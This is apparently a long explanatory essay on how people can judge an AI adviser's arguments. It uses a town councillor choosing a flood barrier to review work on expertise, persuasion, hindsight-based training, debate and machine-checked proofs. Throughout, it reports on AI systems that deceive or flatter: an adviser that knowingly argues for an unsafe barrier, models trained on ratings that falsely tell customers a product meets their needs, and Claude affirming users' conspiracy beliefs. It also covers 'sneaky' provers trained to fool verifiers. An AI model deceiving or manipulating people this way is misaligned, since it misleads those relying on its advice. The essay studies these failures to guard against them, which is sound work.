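Hardwig allowed exceptions for experts who have a stake in the answer, lie, or cover for colleagues. These exceptions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself. They cover version B of the councillor's case, where the adviser knows that the barrier will fail. In version D, where the adviser makes an honest mistake, the councillor is rational but wrong, which Hardwig accepted could happen. Version C, where the adviser is trained to please, is a different kind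 of failure. Hardwig held that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. This adviser may have all the river records, but its recommendation does not depend on them.

Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be an expert. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) defends the idea that it can be a source of epistemic authority, meaning a source whose word is itself a reason to believe, and suggests that one thing can be both an instrument and an expert. The councillor doesn't need to settle this, because people need evidence of reliability whether they are relying on a thermometer or a doctor.

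### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig described a layperson's trust as blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) called this too pessimistic and asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A novice usually can't judge the arguments, but she can watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice infers who has more expertise, and from that who is more likely to be right. He considers quick, smooth replies a weaker sign, since coaching can produce them.

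Quick, smooth replies are a weak sign of expertise, and they are almost worthless as a sign when the adviser is an AI system, because nearly all AI replies are quick and smooth. Answering an opponent's challenges is a stronger sign, but it fails when an argument is obfuscated, because the honest opponent leaves a challenge unanswered and the dishonest side looks more expert. A councillor with only one adviser has no exchange to watch in any case.

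Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if their opinions depend on one another. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however reliable he is, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

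Suppose the councillor starts out thinking the barrier is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and her adviser gives the right verdict on 90% of safe barriers and 90% of unsafe ones. If the adviser says the barrier is safe, she should be 90% confident that it is. The table shows how confident she should be if a second adviser agrees.

| Second adviser | Chance that it agrees if the first is right | Chance that it agrees if the first is wrong | Justified confidence that the barrier is safe |
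|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that always gives the same answer | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| One that repeats the first adviser's verdict 80% of the time, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| A similar model with many of the same blind spots | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| An independent adviser of equal accuracy | 90% | 10% | 99% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that dependent agreement is always worthless and thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Such agreement might have some value if, for example, people followed the guru because he had often been right, since the size of his following would then be evidence about him. But copies of an AI model did not choose the model, so agreement among ten copies provides no such evidence. At most, a fresh copy may avoid a mistake that the first made by chance.

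Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they had the same developer or architecture. Two related versions of Meta's Llama did so on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so a second model's opinion may become less useful as models improve.

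*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data or similar training on human ratings may explain this. However, even independent forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasts wrong.

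Some pairs of models give much more independent answers than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer to a hard science question when at least one of them was wrong. Across four pairs, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The councillor could choose her second adviser on this basis if somebody had measured which models fail together on engineering questions.

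Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they think basic. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of those who award it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, whose members have plenty of credentials but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise.

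The nearest thing an AI system has to an engineer's licence is its test scores. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that companies cannot credibly grade their own models, that academic tests tend to measure narrow things such as how often a model refuses to answer, and that regulators rarely know enough about a subject to design better tests. It proposes that experts write down the standards they use and that AI judges apply them to a model's output, and it tests this on AI reporting of the news. A similar scheme for engineering would give the councillor something like the opinion of a professional body, as long as the AI judges did not share the blind spots of the models they graded.

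Interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The councillor can ask whether the barrier's manufacturer supplied her adviser.

That question would not uncover the motive to please in version C, which came from training. Comparing the adviser with those from other companies would not uncover it either, if those companies also trained their systems on people's approval. Goldman similarly argues that, among human experts, a bias running through a whole field is harder for a novice to detect than one person's bias, because the other experts she consults have it too.

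Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. She may be unable to judge his answers when he gives them, but some become easy to check later. In 2001 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether someone else has fixed it. If a person repeatedly gives answers that others can't check at the time but later find to be right, a novice can infer that he has some expertise without acquiring it herself.

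A short record is weak evidence of an adviser's reliability. An adviser that guesses between two options will get four in a row right one time in 16. To be 95% confident that an adviser errs less than 1% of the time on a given kind of question, a person needs to see about 300 correct answers in a row.

A record of accuracy also doesn't rule out a lie on the next question. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been right four times then gave 24 unsure people an argument for a false answer and persuaded 96% of them.

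All five kinds of evidence require the novice to trust someone else, such as the laboratory that ran the tests or whoever reported the funding. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) concludes that criteria like Goldman's are ways of "extending our trust, not circumventing it". The criteria still help the councillor if she can extend her trust to people who have no connection with the adviser, since a deceptive adviser would then have to deceive them too.

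### Refusing to be moved

An opposite policy is to ignore arguments one cannot assess. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019), Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. Since they could not all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now agrees that a clever argument on the subject makes sense but refuses to change his mind.

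His reason is that false arguments on the subject sound as convincing to him as true ones, so he should keep the opinion he had before, just as he should when a persuader has no truth advantage.

Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises a 2018 book that uses a theory of knowledge to reach a similar policy. For Fantl, being open-minded towards an argument means being willing to lower your confidence if you spend time on it, find every step compelling and cannot expose a flaw. He thinks that people sometimes should not be willing to do this. His first premise is that you can know something is true even when you cannot fault an argument against it. For example, hardly anyone who fails to refute Zeno's argument against motion stops believing that things move. His second is that if you know something, you should do whatever it is a decisive reason to do. His third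 is that the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it move you. So if you know that an argument's conclusion is false, you know that the argument is misleading, and you should disregard it.

Fantl also thinks that amateurs should lower their confidence less than experts when they meet an apparently flawless argument. An amateur can reason that the argument looks good to her because she doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge in this way. Fantl replies that laypeople have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun. But he concedes that an amateur may no longer know she is right once she learns that an expert could not find the flaw either.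 An obfuscated argument would put her in that position.

Fantl's principle doesn't help the councillor, because it applies only to people who already know the answer. He acknowledges that people can't use it to work out whether they know something, and compares it to the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it is empty. That rule is true, but dangerous for someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty.

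Alexander's policy applies to her, but following it would mean rejecting true and useful conclusions along with false ones. If her adviser is right about 95 barriers in 100, ignoring it protects her from five mistakes but deprives her of 95 good answers. People who follow the policy also keep whatever beliefs they started with. Alexander admits that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, and that only people who take arguments seriously can find out that something everyone accepts is wrong. Earlier research that Jones and colleagues cite found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, whereas a believer who followed Alexander's policy would have kept the theory.

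The councillor loses less if she ignores only the argument and still listens to the source. Alexander does this when he accepts what professors of archaeology say about the ancient world. The councillor could give the 200-step argument no weight and still become 95% confident because the adviser has been right about 95% of similar barriers. On that reading, Alexander and Hardwig largely agree, but they would disagree about an adviser with a good record that argued against the established experts.

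### An argument that works as testimony

Testimony gives a listener a reason to believe a claim because of who makes it, whereas a demonstration gives her a reason she can see for herself. An argument she cannot check looks like a demonstration but works as testimony. When the councillor reaches step 73 and cannot tell whether the formula suits the soil, she accepts it on the adviser's word. If she can check 40 of the 200 steps, she is relying on the adviser's word for the other 160, and if the adviser is dishonest, all 160 are suspect.

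Goldman comes closest to describing this, because his indirect justification treats an argument as a sign of the arguer's expertise. But his novice knows she is judging the expert, while the councillor thinks she is judging the barrier. She therefore spends her weekend on questions about the steps, when questions about the adviser would have told her more. She may also end up more confident than the adviser's reliability justifies.

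Experiments give some evidence that arguments persuade people more than their source deserves. When Jones and colleagues had an AI try to talk students out of correct answers, it succeeded 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time when students saw only the AI's answer. The researchers suggest that fluent language may distract people from an adviser's poor record. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing an AI's step-by-step reasoning encourages people to regard the AI as superior to themselves and defer to it.

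Suppose a different adviser tells the councillor, "You cannot check this, but here is my record on 300 similar barriers." None of these writers compares that adviser with the one that presents 200 steps, so the comparison here is an inference from their accounts. The candid adviser seems to treat her better because it gives her the reason that actually supports the belief, in a form she can respond to. She would hesitate if 60 of the 300 barriers had failed, but a flaw in step 73 of the other adviser's argument would not have affected her belief. She also knows she is relying on the adviser, so she is more likely to ask for a second opinion.

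This kind of candour has limits. An adviser's account of its own record is more testimony, so somebody else has to keep the record. A deceptive adviser with a good record could truthfully say the same sentence and then lie about the one barrier that mattered to it. The best adviser would still give the councillor the whole argument, because an engineer might find the flaw and even she would notice if step 12 contradicted step 11. It would also tell her which steps she can check and make clear that she has only its word and its record for the rest.

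### When there is a record to go by

Records are useful only if somebody finds out whether the advice was right. Without that feedback, trust does not follow accuracy, and people may not act even on the differences they notice. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the correct answers still rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the others, but they followed all the advisers about equally on the last question.

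The researchers say feedback is rare outside experiments because people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice can also take years to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. Formal proofs are an exception, since a computer can check them straight away.

Flood barriers are a hard case because they are rarely tested. If 300 towns each have a barrier designed for a once-in-a-century flood, about three of the barriers will face such a flood in an average year, so collecting 300 tests will take about 100 years. Evaluators could instead give the adviser plans of old barriers and ask which ones failed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that an AI system could build a record on forecasts and on hard questions whose answers people can verify later. But a model may have read about the old barriers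 during training, in which case it would be remembering the outcomes, not predicting them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports signs that this happened with some of its forecasting questions.

The system also has to stay the same for its track record to apply. Unlike an engineer's forty years of experience, an AI's record covers only one version of a model. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 until its developer withdrew it, and had to run their fourth experiment with GPT-5. Goldman says novices can infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too, and a new model from the same developer might deserve some trust for a similar reason. The inference is riskier for AI, because a change in training can alter a system's goals as well as its knowledge.

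Finally, the new case has to resemble those in the record. A good record on one subject, or in tests, may not carry over to other subjects or to real use, just as a truth advantage may not. An adviser also cannot build up a record on choices that no later event will settle, such as whether to keep the library open and accept a higher flood risk.

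## Whether later endorsement shows that persuasion was legitimate

When an adviser has no track record, one could ask the people it convinced what they think of it later, once they know more. People tend to disown a belief if they find out that someone manipulated them into it, but have no cause to if they find out that the person gave them good reasons. Jones and Bergen (2024) draw on Susser and colleagues for this contrast in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models. People who were rationally persuaded understand how and why their beliefs changed and come to "authentically endorse" the new ones, whereas people who were manipulated feel "played".

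Susser and colleagues, who regard manipulation as hidden influence, give an example in which it benefits the target. Your friends know that you worry about your weight and that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree you shouldn't do. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues argue that you would still feel manipulated if you later found out why your friends had posted the articles.

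Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on later reflection, of a belief and of how they came to hold it. If this approval is the test of legitimate persuasion, the person whose mind changed judges the persuasion, and nobody else has to decide which appeals to emotion are appropriate.

### From approving a desire to accepting its history

Philosophers developed the idea of endorsement for desires before anyone applied it to persuasion. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about which of their desires should move them. His unwilling addict, quoted in notes from Pomona College, wants the drug but does not want that desire to move him, and can say that the force making him take it is not his own. For Frankfurt, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want. Gerald Dworkin based an account of autonomy on a similar idea.

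A thorough enough influence can change both a person's desires and whether they endorse them. In Mele's example, a dean has a professor brainwashed into working harder, and the professor may be delighted with her new motivation. John Christman, who started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts, therefore added a condition about how the desire arose, which Quante (2012) considers a crucial advance in *Autonomous by default*. As Mele (2020) explains in *History and Personal Autonomy*, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The professor would presumably have resisted the brainwashing, so her delight doesn't settle whether the influence was legitimate.

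Christman devised the condition mainly for desires and left open whether it applies to beliefs. The councillor's case shows why it is hard to extend to beliefs. She attended to the development of her belief for a whole weekend and did not resist it. If attending to the process means attending only to what she could see, she meets the condition in all four versions. If it also means attending to what the adviser knew and wanted, she can meet the condition only if somebody tells her those things.

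### What the councillor might learn later

Her later verdict depends on what she has learned by then. She might learn how the adviser argued and why, see what happens to the barrier, hear the best case against it, or become able to check the argument. The table shows how she would probably judge the adviser's persuasion after each.

| What she learns | A: sound argument | B: adviser knows it is false | C: adviser trained to please | D: honest mistake |
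|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's method and motive | Endorses | Disowns | Probably disowns | Endorses |
| No great flood comes | Endorses | Endorses | Endorses | Endorses |
| A great flood comes | Endorses | Disowns | Depends on whether the barrier holds | Probably disowns |
| The best counterarguments | Depends on who argues better | Depends on who argues better | Depends on who argues better | Depends on who argues better |
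| Enough engineering to check the steps | Endorses | Disowns, if she finds the flaw | Depends on whether the argument is sound | Gives up the belief, if she finds the mistake |

The endorsement test gives the most plausible verdicts when the councillor is told the truth about the adviser's method and motive. She would be angry in version B but not in version D. If she also learned in version D that one step of the argument was wrong, she would give up her belief about the barrier without feeling used, because she could still accept how she came to hold it.

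But the deceptive adviser will not volunteer the truth, and she cannot check what it says about its motives any better than what it says about the soil. She may also still approve after partial disclosure. In version C, the developers could truthfully say that they train their system on users' ratings, and she might think this a sensible way to make it helpful. She would also need to know that it would have argued for the other barrier if that had pleased her more.

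Suppose the cheaper barrier, if it is unsafe, would fail only in a flood that has a 1% chance of coming in any year. The chance that no such flood comes in 30 years is about 74%. If she began 50% confident that the barrier is safe, 30 years without a failure should raise her confidence only to about 57%. She may well feel much surer than that, and grateful to an adviser that deceived her.

Luck can also make a bad argument look sound. A barrier the adviser expected to fail might survive the flood because the builders used more concrete than the plans required. If the barrier failed, she could not tell from that alone whether the adviser had lied or made a mistake. Hindsight may also have distorted her memory of how sure she was and why.

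Counterarguments help her most when the adviser has left out something she can understand, such as the collapse of a similar barrier elsewhere. They help much less when she can't assess them either. In version A, a skilled opponent could build an obfuscated argument that the safe barrier is dangerous, and she might reject a true belief that she got from an honest adviser. In version B, an honest opponent might be able to say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Her verdict may also depend on who spoke last, as Scott Alexander's did when he found Velikovsky and his critics convincing in turn.

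The councillor could not check the argument during her weekend, and thinking about it again with the same knowledge will not change that. A defender of the endorsement test may therefore ask what she would think if she trained as an engineer. The training would probably let her find an ordinary mistake, but even able critics cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

Training could also change what she cares about. After ten years as an engineer, she might want wider safety margins and care less about the money the town saved. If she then regretted her vote even though every step of the argument was sound, her regret would show what an engineer would have chosen, not that anyone had manipulated her when she was a councillor. And if the only question is whether the steps are sound, it hardly matters that the engineer is her later self, because she could hire any competent engineer to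 check them before the vote.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the endorsement test can fairly say that legitimate persuasion need not lead to the truth. An honest engineer who gives a town mistaken advice has not wronged it in the way a liar has, and full disclosure of method and motive would correctly show that the engineer's persuasion was legitimate and the liar's was not. On this view, the only difficulty is finding out the facts about the adviser, which is a difficulty for every account that judges persuasion by the persuader's conduct.

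They can also refuse to count some approval. Christman added that the person's failure to resist must not be explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that the reflection must be at least minimally rational. These conditions exclude the approval of someone who is drugged or exhausted, but not the councillor's, because she can reflect for as long as she likes and still lack the engineering knowledge to check the argument.

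The philosopher Allen Wood sets a stronger requirement. He holds that manipulation undermines ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter lucidly and without error. "Without error" deals with version B, because a councillor who made no errors would notice the flaw. But anyone who applies the requirement must already know where the error is, and then her approval doesn't help them decide whether she was manipulated.

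A more modest defence would treat disapproval as better evidence than approval. If she rejects the belief after a full and true account of how she formed it, something was probably wrong, whereas her approval may mean only that she still can't see the problem. But disapproval can mislead too, since a councillor whose voters punish her for the barrier has a motive to say that the adviser tricked her. Christman himself, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, considered the worry that requiring self-reflection assumes more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

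### Rating the advice after seeing the result

AI developers face this question in practice when they train models on people's ratings. They usually collect ratings right after the conversation, so raters have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice can affect their guess. A model can therefore get higher ratings by making people too optimistic.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The researchers trained small language models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the adviser could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customer and chose one product or none. It then simulated the result, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed, and only then judged which of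 two conversations had been better. For comparison, the researchers trained other advisers on judgements made before the result.

As training on immediate judgements went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose and the real benefit to them fell. In one example, a customer needed an 8K screen and none of the three televisions had one. The adviser trained on immediate judgements said two did, while the one trained on hindsight said none did.

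The researchers then had 200 people shop with one adviser or the other. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
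| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. People could hardly tell the two advisers apart until they learned the result, so their immediate ratings were a poor guide to which adviser had served them well.

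These customers could judge the advice much better than the councillor could, because one fact settled whether it was good and the researchers told them that fact. For a flood barrier, the simulation would have to predict whether the barrier fails. Liang and colleagues argue that the method tolerates some errors in the simulation. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, the adviser cannot influence its predictions and gains nothing by raising false hopes. This would reduce the incentive that produces version C. It would not prevent version D, because a simulator with the same error about the soil would predict that the barrier holds, and the training would reward the bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

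### When the adviser can change the judge

Simulated hindsight also treats the customer's wishes as fixed, so the shopper who needed an 8K screen before the conversation still needs one afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change what people want.

In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She endorses the influence, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

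In the mathematical version, a person can be in different cognitive states, which include beliefs, emotions and preferences, and scores the AI's actions differently in each. Bob initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same action at +100. If developers add up his scores as he gives them, the AI loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so its total becomes positive at the third step. If they score every step by his final opinion, the total is positive from the first step. Carroll and colleagues call this second rule a "carte blanche for influence incentives", and they think the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles it.

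Judging by the earlier self's wishes is also unreliable. An AI that served Bob's initial wishes would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. Their character Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an assistant that served his original ambition would make him miserable. Judging every outcome by one set of wishes, which is roughly what Wood's error-free chooser would supply, requires someone to decide whose wishes to use.

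Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most demanding rule allows an influence only if the person, in every state they could be in, would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. Under this rule, the AI would do nothing in Bob's case.

They also point out that Bob's scores could be the same in a case where the influence seems desirable. A child who hates piano practice and later becomes an adult who is glad of it would show the same pattern. So neither the later self's approval nor the earlier self's objection can distinguish education from indoctrination. The councillor is better off than Bob in one respect, since she wants the barrier to hold both before and after the weekend. But the adviser has still changed the person who judges its advice, because she now believes that the barrier will hold.

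### How users rated conversations that misled them

Evidence from real conversations suggests that people often feel no regret when the harm is a false belief. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken people's judgement by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or leading them to hand over decisions that ought to express their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025.

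The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down over roughly a year. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the text showed signs that the harm had happened, the share was well below average if people had acted against their own values or made value judgements that weren't their own, but above average if they had adopted false beliefs.

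Users mostly regretted sending partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe in conspiracies against them were more likely to thank Claude, and most went on believing. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

The study's definitions explain part of this difference. It often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. It identified distorted beliefs from signs that the user had accepted them, which makes a good rating likely. It also relied on an AI system to decide which beliefs were distorted. The ratings cover whole conversations, and Anthropic's summary notes that the people who give them may not be typical users. But the high ratings for distorted beliefs would be hard to explain if people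 usually noticed when a conversation had misled them.

Few of these cases involved anything like a 200-step argument. Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing emphatically with what users already suspected, and rarely by inventing facts. Anthropic stresses that the users actively sought this out. Many of them could have checked more than the councillor can, for instance by asking a friend whether the evidence of a plot was any good. But those who did not check had no reason to withdraw their approval.

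Ratings can also carry the problem into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model built to score answers during training and favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. On prompts written to invite answers that weaken people's judgement, the model sometimes preferred those answers.

Developers could ask users for a second rating weeks later. This would probably catch more cases where people regret a message, since they may never return to the conversation to say so. It would help much less with someone who still believes in the conspiracy, since they would presumably give another thumbs up.

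## Limiting persuasion to claims that people can check

The councillor can approve or regret the adviser's influence only after the town has built the barrier. The checkability condition would protect her before she votes by limiting how an AI may persuade people. Under this condition, an AI may try to change someone's mind only through steps that the person, or a tool they have grounds to trust, can verify. To apply it, an evaluator needs to know what the listener can check, but not whether the conclusion is true or what the adviser wants.

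The councillor can check a fact if she can look it up, such as the height the river reached in 1968. She can check a step if she can see that it follows from earlier ones, for example that a wall that can bear 50 tonnes can also bear 30. She can check the whole argument only if she has good reason to believe that its steps together establish the conclusion and that the adviser has left out nothing that would overturn it. Even if she can check every fact and step, the adviser could still mislead her about the whole argument.

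Whether an argument meets the condition also depends on the listener. The same argument about soil may meet it for an engineer but not for her. A tool counts only if she has independent reasons to trust it, so a calculator from the barrier's manufacturer would not count until someone else had tested it.

### Writing answers that a weaker reader can check

Links to sources let people check facts, and in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the councillor cannot learn from a source for the soil's drainage rate whether the adviser put that rate into the right formula.

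Developers can also train a model to write out its steps so that a less capable reader can check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models, called verifiers, to predict whether a solution to a math problem was correct. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

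But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training had made honest answers clearer and dishonest ones more convincing, so a reader who sees a tidy solution doesn't know whether it is honest. The method therefore protects her only if the developer keeps the sneaky version from reaching the public.

Training for clarity also lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner's team called the legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the model trained for checkable solutions got about 60% of school mathematics problems right, while one trained only to be correct got 80%. Kim and Lee instead train one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form while keeping its answers. On 1,024 test problems, their solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator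 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the older way.

Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also point out that the older method may have done badly partly because its models could not reason before writing. Both methods need problems with known answers to train the verifier, so a developer who used them for flood barriers would have to assume that what the verifier learned from easier problems still applied.

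A solution can also look checkable when it isn't. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning may be coherent from one line to the next and still skip a critical part that only a strong model could fill in.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Of all arguments, formal proofs come closest to being fully checkable. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how strongly waves can focus and for how long. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day, and later published both.

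Lean checks every step, so it catches even flaws that are hard to find. A reader can rely on the result without understanding any of the argument. She has grounds to trust Lean because it is a fixed program that the model did not write and that checks every proof the same way.

Lean checks whether the proof is valid, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. If the Lean file had stated only the two-dimensional case, which three mathematicians had already proved in 2019, Lean would have accepted a proof of that too. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, since an expert needs to read only the final theorem and the definitions it uses.

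People do not always check such claims straight away. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results on 6 October 2026. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the announcement, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

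A Lean proof may also cover only some of a paper's claims. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved a four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but not the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many. Readers who are told that Lean checked a result therefore need to find out which claims the check covered.

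For the flood barrier, Lean could check the reasoning from the premises to the conclusion, but not the premises. It could confirm that if the soil drains at a certain rate and the river stays below a certain height, the load never exceeds the wall's strength. The councillor's engineer would then have to read one statement, test the soil and check the river records, which is far less work than checking 200 steps. Such proofs are becoming easier to get because AI systems can now turn ordinary proofs into machine-checkable ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this ability is changing mathematics.

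### When sound steps do not add up

Without a tool that checks everything, people have to check some steps of an argument and guess about the rest. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. A careful reader would accept any one step, but the chance that all 200 are right is only about 13% (0.99^200). So approving each step separately is a poor reason to accept the conclusion.

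Robust arguments, which fail only if many of their steps are wrong, avoid this problem. Suppose that in a certain kind of argument, at least 5% of the steps must be bad if the conclusion is false. If a checker picks steps at random from an argument for a false conclusion, the chance that 59 of them are all sound is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The argument's length doesn't matter, so 59 checks are enough for a thousand steps or a million. If the checker starts out 50% confident in the conclusion, 59 clean checks justify about 95% confidence.

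The calculation assumes that the councillor recognises every bad step she checks. If she misses half of them, the chance of 59 clean checks rises to about 22%, and she needs 119 clean checks to get it below 5%. The adviser must also write out the whole argument before anyone picks the steps, or it could repair the ones picked. The councillor can check only the sums, so she would need an engineer to check steps picked at random from all 200.

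An argument usually becomes robust by drawing on independent evidence. The adviser could add a test on a scale model, the records of similar barriers and a second calculation by a different method, so that no single mistake would invalidate the argument. But sampling the argument's steps cannot confirm the 5% figure, which is a claim about the whole argument. Someone has to work out how the conclusion depends on the steps, and whether the evidence is as independent as it seems. For example, the survival of ten barriers may count as only one piece of evidence if the same river protected them all from floods.

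### A debate in which nobody has to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar idea in prover-estimator debate, a method for training AI systems that they designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. In older forms of debate, the opponent loses if it cannot say which step is wrong. In theirs, the opponent, or estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be right. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how it works:

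1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and they repeat the process until the claims are small enough for a person to judge.

In each round the judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one. If they aren't, the prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the error and loses the same number if it didn't. In the last round the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. The points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round, so a prover that has told the truth throughout and catches an error by the estimator late gains more than it has lost.

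Suppose the prover argues that an unsafe barrier is safe. It splits the claim into five parts, exactly one of which is false, but neither it nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each part an 80% chance of being true while ruling out that all five are true. The prover has to pick a part on which this estimate is badly wrong, but it can't identify one. If it picks at random, it will probably pick a true part, on which the estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If it then splits that part into five, the error shrinks to about four points. Because rewards depend on the size of the error, hiding the flaw earns the prover very little.

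Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a lying prover's average gains in this way with not much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover is sure to do better only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the probability of the whole. In their example, the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. If each study's result has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4%. In a chain of 200 steps that all have to hold, a 0.5% chance of error in each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong, if no two errors ever occur together.

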